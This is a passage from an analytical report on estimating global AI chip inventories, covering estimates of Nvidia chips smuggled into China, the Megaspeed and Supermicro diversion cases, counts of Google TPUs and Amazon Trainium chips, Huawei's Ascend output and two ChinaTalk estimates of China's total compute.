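| Total | 280,000 | | 190,000 |

Epoch AI also takes off about 20% for errors in the reports, which leaves 152,000 H100e. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that appear in known cases. The detection rate makes an enormous difference:

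| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Not in any known case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 | 1,368,000 |
| 25% | 608,000 | 456,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 38,000 |

The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input and records the spread of the results. Its median is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the simplified version gives almost the same range, so this assumption causes most of the spread. Uncertainty about how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China matters much less. At a 25% detection rate, the total would be about 430,000 if none of them did and about 780,000 if all of them did.

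Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than some other illicit goods because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable for large schemes that keep using the same buyer, but less so for small sellers, and recent shipments may be part of investigations that are still secret. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. If the highest rate is 60%, the lowest total in the simplified version would be about 250,000.

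New cases don't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Suppose prosecutors proved that another 20,000 H100e had reached China. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, the model would add 80,000 to its total. But if those 20,000 were already among the 456,000 it counts as undetected, the total should stay the same and the detection rate should rise to 28%. We can't tell from the cases alone which adjustment is right.

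### Counting from the market in China

The resale model estimates how many smuggled chips Chinese dealers sell, so it does not need a detection rate. Reporters can count the dealers, who advertise because selling these chips is legal inside China. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. One dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

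From such reports, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range, measured as a ratio, is about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. This raises the figure to 117,000 / 0.82 ≈ 143,000. The full model gives a higher number partly because a few very large dealers raise the average.

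Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for the number of dealers and their sales gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Those combinations are unlikely, but they show how little the evidence rules out. The *Journal* spoke to 25 of the distributors and the *Times* to 11 of the shops, so the sales figures for most dealers are guesses. Several dealers could also have been advertising the same stock.

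The evidence for 2025 includes fewer counts of dealers, so Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States restricted the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in those months, and one dealer handled almost $400 million. Over both years, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

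### Combining the two models

Epoch AI averages the results of the two models, giving the diversion model more weight because its cases contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000 because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose each model gave 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, all equally likely. The median of each would be 500,000. But pairing every result from one model with every result from the other gives nine averages:

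300,000, 400,000, 400,000, 500,000, 650,000, 650,000, 750,000, 750,000, 1,000,000

Their median is 650,000, so some of the gap between 530,000 and 660,000 comes from how the models were combined, not from new evidence about smuggling.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a lower result from one model often offsets a high result from the other. That is justified only if the models' errors are independent, but the models share some evidence, since five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale side. The *Financial Times* investigation often mentioned Supermicro products, so some of the chips it found on sale may be the same ones that prosecutors say left through the Supermicro scheme. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

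### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates look like independent support. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own medians:

| Year | Earlier estimate by | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI's chips | Epoch AI's H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
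| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The three sets of numbers aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its 2024 dealer count and most of its assumptions about dealers' sales from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion model is the main new evidence, and it depends heavily on two cases.

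The estimates differ more in capacity than in the number of chips. Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates about 23% more chips than the other two estimates combined but 47% more H100e, because it thinks smugglers moved more of the newer models. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the *Financial Times* described as the most widely available model on the black market. A material balance uses the number of chips, so the estimates are somewhat more useful for a baseline than the gap in capacity suggests.

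All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate through 2026, it would have added another 480,000 H100e. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether smuggling has since sped up or slowed down, because the United States has loosened some controls on paper and investigators have disrupted several large operations.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a useful example because the evidence is a simple material balance. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs:

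136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips to explain

Diversion could explain the difference between the two figures, but chips could also have been in storage, on their way to a site, or in a building that Nvidia hadn't catalogued. Nvidia might also have made its list before the last imports arrived. The two sources might have used different units, since Nvidia has sometimes counted a Blackwell as two GPUs, but prices make this unlikely. Bloomberg valued the imports at $4.6 billion, which is about $33,800 each for 136,000 chips, a normal price. If there were only 86,000 chips, they would have cost about $53,500 each, which is more per chip than even the expensive Blackwell racks.

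The Department of Justice (2026) says the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It announced no charges in its statement of 17 November 2026.

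On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them US goods and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the rule, notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* reports that, according to the company, the firm will also carry out a comprehensive inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could account for some or all of the 50,000 chips, although investigators would want to check a count that the company paid for.

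New documents suggest the company's purchases were larger, but they don't settle where the chips went. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). That is almost three times the value of the imports Bloomberg found, but a contract doesn't guarantee delivery, and some chips may appear in more than one contract.

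Two of the transactions may overlap. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia, descoperite într-o investigație*, a Romanian account of the Reuters report, describes one document that records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and another that records an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion. Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system, which fits a rack of 72 chips. At 72 chips per system, the documents cover about 76,000 chips if the purchases are separate, or about 44,000 if the 440 systems are part of the 615. Mediafax adds that the records don't prove that anyone shipped the hardware to China illegally.

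### Supermicro

The Supermicro case has gone further in court, but the number of diverted chips is still uncertain. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be Supermicro and isn't a defendant.

The often-quoted figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* says that prosecutors specifically allege diversion of at least $510 million of them, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment also claims that most of the company's servers went to China. Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, and the same conversion gives:

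| What is counted | Value | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's purchases | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Half of them | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| The specific shipments alleged | $510 million | 16,000 | 29,000 |

An inventory that used the first row as the number of smuggled chips could overstate it by a factor of five.

In October 2026 one of the three men, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea establishes his own part in the scheme but not, by itself, how many servers reached China. A Supermicro co-founder denies the charges, and the third man, a sales manager, is a fugitive. Both are presumed innocent.

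Prosecutors also allege that members of the scheme deceived a US official who came to inspect the servers. So an inspector who finds the right number of machines still has to confirm that they are the ones in the sales records.

### Traces inside China

Some smuggled chips leave records after they arrive. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

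At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would contain about 440 chips. Adding the 56 brings the total to about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Since C4ADS counted only chips named in documents, the comparison is weak evidence about whether Epoch AI's total is too high.

Loan documents contain better details. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, explains how reporters identified the Blackwell rack found in Shanghai. A Chinese firm had offered it as collateral for a loan, and the filing included the rack's serial number. The reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which gave the manufacturer, Gigabyte, and the model. Another firm at the same data centre had listed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so the reporters couldn't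 trace them the same way. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed, the company Huang founded, diverted hardware to the site.

The same report describes a shipment that customs statistics would have hidden. In May 2025 one of the firms received $11 million of goods from Malaysia, described as "storage chassis" but declared under the code for computing servers. They cost about $264,000 each, far too much for a storage chassis but about right for a server with eight Hopper chips. The shipment would then have contained about 42 servers, or 330 chips.

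### What a prompt count could still find

Inspectors who can't enter China can still find out which chips are missing from the companies that bought them. If vendors' delivery files list serial numbers, inspectors can visit each buyer and check which of its chips are present. For example, if some of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips turned up in a warehouse, inspectors would have the serial numbers of the rest. They could then correct the totals for the countries where the missing chips were supposed to be, even without knowing where they had gone.

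This works much better soon after a sale, because a buyer can claim that missing chips wore out. Suppose a company received 136,000 chips and 50,000 are missing. If chips can fail at up to 10% a year, failures could explain at most 13,600 of the missing chips after one year. After four years they could explain:

136,000 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 46,800

By then the company could attribute nearly the whole gap to failed chips, and there would be no evidence of diversion, unless it had been required to prove each failure when it happened.

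Counting chips soon could also replace the assumed detection rate with a measurement. Suppose vendors' files show that buyers in one region received 500,000 chips, and inspectors visit a random group of buyers that received 50,000. If they find only 46,000, then 8% are missing, which suggests that about 40,000 are missing across the region. A few big schemes may account for most diversion, as in the known cases, so inspectors should visit all the largest buyers and sample only the others. If a buyer no longer exists, inspectors would have to count all its chips as missing until someone found them.

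The count would be least useful for chips that entered China in small lots through dealers, because the original buyer may have been one of hundreds of small companies. Finding those chips would probably require access to Chinese data centres. An inspector there could read the serial numbers from the 32 H200 servers in Shanghai. If Gigabyte still had its sales files, they should show who first bought the servers.

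## Chips that never pass through a commercial sale

Two large groups of chips are missing from the sales files that vendors such as Nvidia keep. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design chips for their own data centres, so they usually issue no invoice to an outside customer. Huawei and other Chinese companies sell their chips but keep the sales files in China, where most of the factories that make the chips are.

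### Google's chips

Google buys its finished TPUs from Broadcom, so Broadcom's invoices should show how many it delivered. Outsiders can't see the invoices, but they can see Broadcom's revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI calculates Google's spending this way:

1. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware.
2. About 65% of that came from custom processors, or $13 billion.
3. Google accounted for about 90% of the custom processors, or roughly $12 billion.

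Broadcom doesn't publish its prices, so to turn this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and then allows for Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, the price is:

$5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

The price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's median is $12,000, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

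The mix of models matters even more. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion would buy 1 million TPUv7s or 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e. Epoch AI narrows down the mix by tracking when each model went into production, which helps because Google's suppliers usually switch quickly from one generation to the next.

The mix of TPUs can change quickly. Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are about 800,000 TPUs and 2 million H100e. It also reports that the number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their capacity doubled, which raised the average from about 2.1 H100e per chip to 2.5. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so some of the chips were probably newer models. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that the company had begun shipping the next model, the v8i.

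His other remarks suggest Broadcom's revenue is becoming a less reliable guide. Broadcom now also ships a chip designed by OpenAI, so outsiders have to divide its revenue among more customers. The chip company MediaTek is working on another TPU, the v8t, which Broadcom's accounts won't include. But Broadcom delivered TPUs to Anthropic, and sales like that should leave ordinary invoices.

### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

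Amazon designs its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with some help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip. According to Epoch AI, Marvell and Alchip reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs, so their accounts are less useful for counting chips.

Epoch AI therefore started from two large Amazon sites, which it thinks held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025. It assumed that these sites had 70% to 85% of the Trainium2s used by Anthropic, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. With the middle of each range, the total is:

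1,034,000 / (0.775 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8 million

Epoch AI's full model gave an estimate of 1.9 million Trainium2s, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". If Epoch AI was right about the two sites, they held 74% of all Trainium2s, not the 58% implied by the middle of its ranges. Epoch AI had probably overestimated the number of chips elsewhere, which satellite images of the two sites couldn't show.

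Even Amazon's figure is slightly ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or running. It also leaves out Amazon's other chip models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received between 200,000 and 1 million older chips in 2024, each about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. It had no good figure for the newer Trainium3, so it left that chip out of its total.

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chip. Epoch AI believes the designers missing from its sales total, including these two, together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their share of the chip count could be larger, so anyone compiling a baseline inventory would have to ask Meta and Microsoft directly.

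Foundry, memory and customs records also cover these chips, but the compilers would need to know that the customer in a record may be a design partner. TSMC's customer for Google's TPU, for example, is Broadcom. In its data on chip components, Epoch AI assigns the processors, memory and packaging to Google and Amazon instead of their design partners.

Customs records are hard to use for counting these chips because the count depends on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. If Amazon declared $1 billion of them at that price, the shipment would contain 250,000 chips, or about 167,000 H100e. A researcher who assumed the chips were H100s at $25,000 each would count only 40,000.

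### Estimating Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Analysts estimate the number from the supply of their two main parts, processors and memory.

For processors, the calculation reverses Epoch AI's wafer formula, going from the number of wafers to the number of chips.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two large dies, which are single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each die is about 665 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of them. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), calculates that if 70% of Huawei's small phone processors worked, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would. By the same rule, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, enough for about seven chips per wafer. But if only 50% of the phone processors worked, about 3.5% of the 910C's dies would,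 enough for between one and two chips per wafer. So someone who knew exactly how many wafers Huawei had bought could still be wrong about its output by a factor of five.

Processors don't seem to be the tightest limit on Huawei's output. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that China's main foundry, SMIC, could process about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. At seven chips per wafer, less than a quarter of that capacity would be enough for more than 800,000 Ascends a year. Patel and colleagues conclude that Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory.

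They think Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks, mostly from Samsung, before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses this figure to work out how many 910Cs Huawei could still make with the stockpile in 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that a fifth of the chips fail during packaging. The older 910B needs four stacks and the 910C needs eight:

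Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million

Left for 2026: 2.8 million, enough for 2.8 million × 0.8 / 8 = 280,000 chips

If Huawei had got 70% of the stacks, it could make only 150,000 more chips. With 90%, it could make 410,000.

Epoch AI then adds the chips that Huawei could make with other memory:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
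|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 280,000 |
| Foreign memory smuggled in 2025 | 150,000 |
| Foreign memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI estimated them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

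### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI also collects estimates from the US Commerce Department, the research firm Bernstein, Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. Two other sources help set the range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately high assumptions to test whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, estimates combined shipments from all Chinese vendors.

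| Who | When | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | By September 2025 | 200,000 | |
| Bloomberg, 910C only | 2025 | 300,000 | 600,000 planned |
| Bernstein | Undated | 700,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 without more foreign memory |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | Undated | 800,000 | 2 million |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, on Huawei's expectations | 2026 | | 1.5 million |
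| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| DIGITIMES, all Chinese vendors | Undated | About 900,000 (implied by its growth rate) | 2.1 million |

The 2025 figures differ partly in what they count. The Commerce Department may have left out chips with foreign parts, and Bloomberg's figure covers only one model. Patel and colleagues also distinguish dies from finished chips. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million Ascends, far more than Huawei had memory for, so an estimate based on the foundry's die output would give nearly twice as many chips as a count of finished ones.

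The mix of models also affects estimates of capacity. Bernstein estimates that Huawei made equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 80% were 910Cs, which are over twice as powerful. Their totals differ by only 15% in chips but by more than 40% in capacity, at about 390,000 and 555,000 H100e using Epoch AI's conversion rates.

Some estimates agree partly because they aren't independent. Epoch AI based its 2025 figure mainly on the one from SemiAnalysis. Its 2026 total matches what *The Wall Street Journal* says Huawei expects, but half of that total comes from another report of Huawei's own plans, which could turn out to be optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascends, compared with about three months for similar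 chips at TSMC. At that rate, some of the chips that SMIC starts in 2026 won't be ready until 2027.

The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because Huawei found a way around the memory shortage. In 2025 Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei then designed the Ascend 950PR for a stage of running models that doesn't need such fast memory. That chip accounts for half of Epoch AI's total. An estimate based on one scarce part can be badly wrong if the manufacturer finds a way to do without it.

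Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, makes far fewer AI chips than Huawei but discloses more, so its chips are much easier to count. Its annual report lists 127,673 chips made in 2025 and 117,436 sold. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices from the number sold, leaving about 110,000 AI chips, or roughly 29,000 H100e.

### Processors that TSMC made for Huawei

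Huawei also got processors from TSMC, despite US export controls. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company. These are analysts' accounts, not court findings, but Epoch AI also cites a teardown of a 910C that found processors made by TSMC.

The dies would have been enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. By the SemiAnalysis figures, those chips contained about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.

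Orders placed through a front company would leave TSMC's files with the right number of dies but the wrong customer. An inventory based on those files would attribute the chips to the wrong company, or leave them out if the customer didn't seem to make AI chips. Inspectors could correct this by comparing the designs in TSMC's files with the dies in Ascends. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to get networking chips and server processors from TSMC, which would free SMIC's factories to make more Ascends.

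### The share of new capacity without vendor sales records

A rough calculation for 2025 shows how much new capacity ordinary vendors' sales files would miss. Epoch AI estimates that companies sold more than 10 million H100e that year. About 1.1 million were Trainium2s, each equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100. The TPU estimate is less direct. Epoch AI puts total TPU capacity at almost 4 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about 62% of Google's TPU spending in 2024 and 2025 came in the second year, which suggests about 2.5 million H100e for 2025. The true figure would be lower if the total includes chips from before 2024, and higher if newer chips provided more compute per dollar.

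| New capacity in 2025 | H100e | Share of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2,500,000 | 25% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 730,000 | 7% |
| Huawei and Cambricon | 560,000 | 6% |
| Total | 3,790,000 | 38% |

The world total was more than 10 million, so the true shares are a little lower, and about a third is a reasonable overall figure. Most of this capacity can be traced, because Google, Amazon, Broadcom and TSMC have records of it that the US and Taiwanese governments could ask for. The roughly 5% made by Chinese companies is harder to trace.

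That part is shrinking as a share of capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. If Cambricon also meets its reported target of 500,000 chips, and they are no more powerful than its current ones, the two companies will make about 1 million H100e, 1.8 times as much as in 2025. World sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the Chinese companies' share would fall to about 4%. (Smaller Chinese designers would add something in both years.)

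The Chinese share, counted in chips, seems to be rising. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 18% as many chips as Nvidia in 2025 and will make about 25% as many in 2026. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship about 13% of the world's high-end AI chips in 2026. The gap in the records would therefore matter more for a material balance than one would expect from the 4%.

The trend is unclear for chips that cloud companies design themselves. If world sales grew steadily at 2.5-fold a year from about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, TPUs made up about 14% of new capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third.

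### Whether Chinese production will end traceability

Epoch AI's projections suggest that, at least this decade, China won't make so many chips that counting the rest becomes pointless, as some people worry. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, with an upper bound of 6%. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with high assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations puts its output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, when Huawei would make 4 million chips.

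Epoch AI gives two reasons. Huawei is short of memory now, and by 2028, when China should be making much more of it, Nvidia's chips will have pulled further ahead. Nvidia's expected output would have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and about nine times as much in 2028.

Patel and colleagues are less confident that the limits will last. They say SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity, and that Huawei is building its own factories, which by some reports could together produce more than SMIC. They calculate that with enough memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They also think Chinese memory makers could improve faster than they forecast. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China's memory supply, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of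 what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but not far below all the AI compute the world had bought by the end of 2025.

Even the pessimistic projection for Huawei, 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028, would leave about 1 million H100e to find, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Huawei's Ascend chips may be less useful for training than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and went back to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

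For an inventory, the source of the parts may matter more than Huawei's market share. Most Ascends made by the end of 2025 contained foreign memory, and many contained TSMC's dies. Inspectors could therefore use Samsung's and TSMC's records to set an upper limit on their number without help from China. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 990,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 could use Chinese memory, and their processors will come mostly from SMIC. To count those, inspectors would need records from factories in China.

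## Adding up one country's total: China

With estimates for smuggled and Chinese-made chips, outsiders can add up a total for China without any declaration from its government. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published two estimates of the total on consecutive days. One author counted chips and the other estimated how much computing Chinese companies need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and neither had seen the other's number.

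### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four groups of chips:

| Group | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

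Legal imports are the most certain group, because Nvidia designed most of the imported models specially for China and publishes accounts. The group contains about 2 million chips. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but only half of their capacity.

Chinese-designed chips also vary widely in capacity. Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends provide about 700,000 H100e, while nine smaller designers made almost as many chips with a combined capacity of only about 204,000. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in this group's total to the conversion into H100e, but the number of Ascends is also in dispute. If Huawei made 200,000 in 2025, as the US Commerce Department said, rather than the 800,000 Epoch AI estimates, the total would fall by roughly 340,000 H100e, almost to the bottom of its interval.

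The smuggling estimate changes as new cases become public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which raised it to 312,000.

ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity by listing foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, setting a range for each, and scaling up the total to allow for sites nobody has found. The biggest unknown was a cluster that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses in the Malaysian state of Johor. Rentals inside the United States are just as hard to estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power.

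The total's interval runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.82 million). The true total would lie at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. This narrower interval assumes the four separate intervals are wide enough, which is doubtful for smuggling and rentals.

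### What is actually in China

Only the first three groups are in China, and they total about 1.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.1 to 3.0 million. An inventory organised by location would list the rented chips under Malaysia and the other host countries, so using the 2.8 million figure for China would count those chips twice.

Epoch AI's figures give a similar total for the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes its 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million. It also says the diverted or missing chips in known cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.36 million. The totals agree partly because Epoch AI's figure is higher for smuggling and lower for everything else.

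*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known clusters and found that China had 15% of the computing performance in its dataset. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is lower, at about 10% of the capacity added since 2022. With a world total of 20 million H100e, that difference would be a million H100e. Both estimates could be right, because they cover different periods and different sets of machines.

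Smuggling affects the number of chips in China less than their total capacity. Epoch AI puts ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate at 378,000 chips, which brings the number in China to about 4.8 million. Smuggled chips are 8% of that number but a quarter of the capacity, because smugglers prefer powerful models. At the high end of ChinaTalk's range, the number of chips would rise by 13% and the capacity by almost half. Smuggling would therefore distort a material balance less than one would expect from the H100e figures.

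The sum leaves out some hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. If each had a quarter of an H100's speed, they would add 250,000 H100e. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* mentions a large stock of H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong, which an inventory would have to list somewhere. ChinaTalk also didn't subtract chips that had failed, which would lower the total.

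### Counting the work

The second estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, works backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips:

1. Running finished models for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses takes about 237,000 H100e at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs at least 431,000 H100e.
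3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works for four months of the year and is busy 80% of that time, or 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. The minimum is therefore about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20% of China's chips are in use, so the total is 558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

Many of the inputs are guesses. The training figure starts from the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which the article raises by half because Chinese labs have reasons to understate it. The largest single use, business customers' software, rests on an assumption that Chinese firms use about 40% as much as American ones. But the last step matters most, and the article itself gives a range of 10% to 30% for it:

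| Share of chips in use | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

The method can therefore produce any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million. That range covers nearly the whole supply-side interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the method could hardly have contradicted the first estimate. The results were compared only afterwards, so there is no reason to think anyone chose 20% to make them match, but 15% or 25% would have been about as easy to defend.

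The calculation may also allow for idle chips twice. The article describes the 20% as the share of all China's chips operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because steps 2 and 3 made room for them. The number running at an average moment is much smaller:

237,000 + 298,000,000 / 8,760 hours ≈ 271,000 H100e

Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total of 2.8 million. Reaching the published total requires assuming that four-fifths of China's chips are in reserve, in transit or not yet fully online, in addition to the ordinary idle time of the rest.

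Some Chinese chips certainly sit idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese government research institute, reports that loads vary widely between AI computing centres, especially among those led by local governments and state-owned investors. This variation makes a low average believable, but also gives reason to distrust any single percentage for the whole country.

### The November revision

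Rented capacity made up 36% of ChinaTalk's total in April and roughly a fifth in November 2026, when ChinaTalk used a new model.

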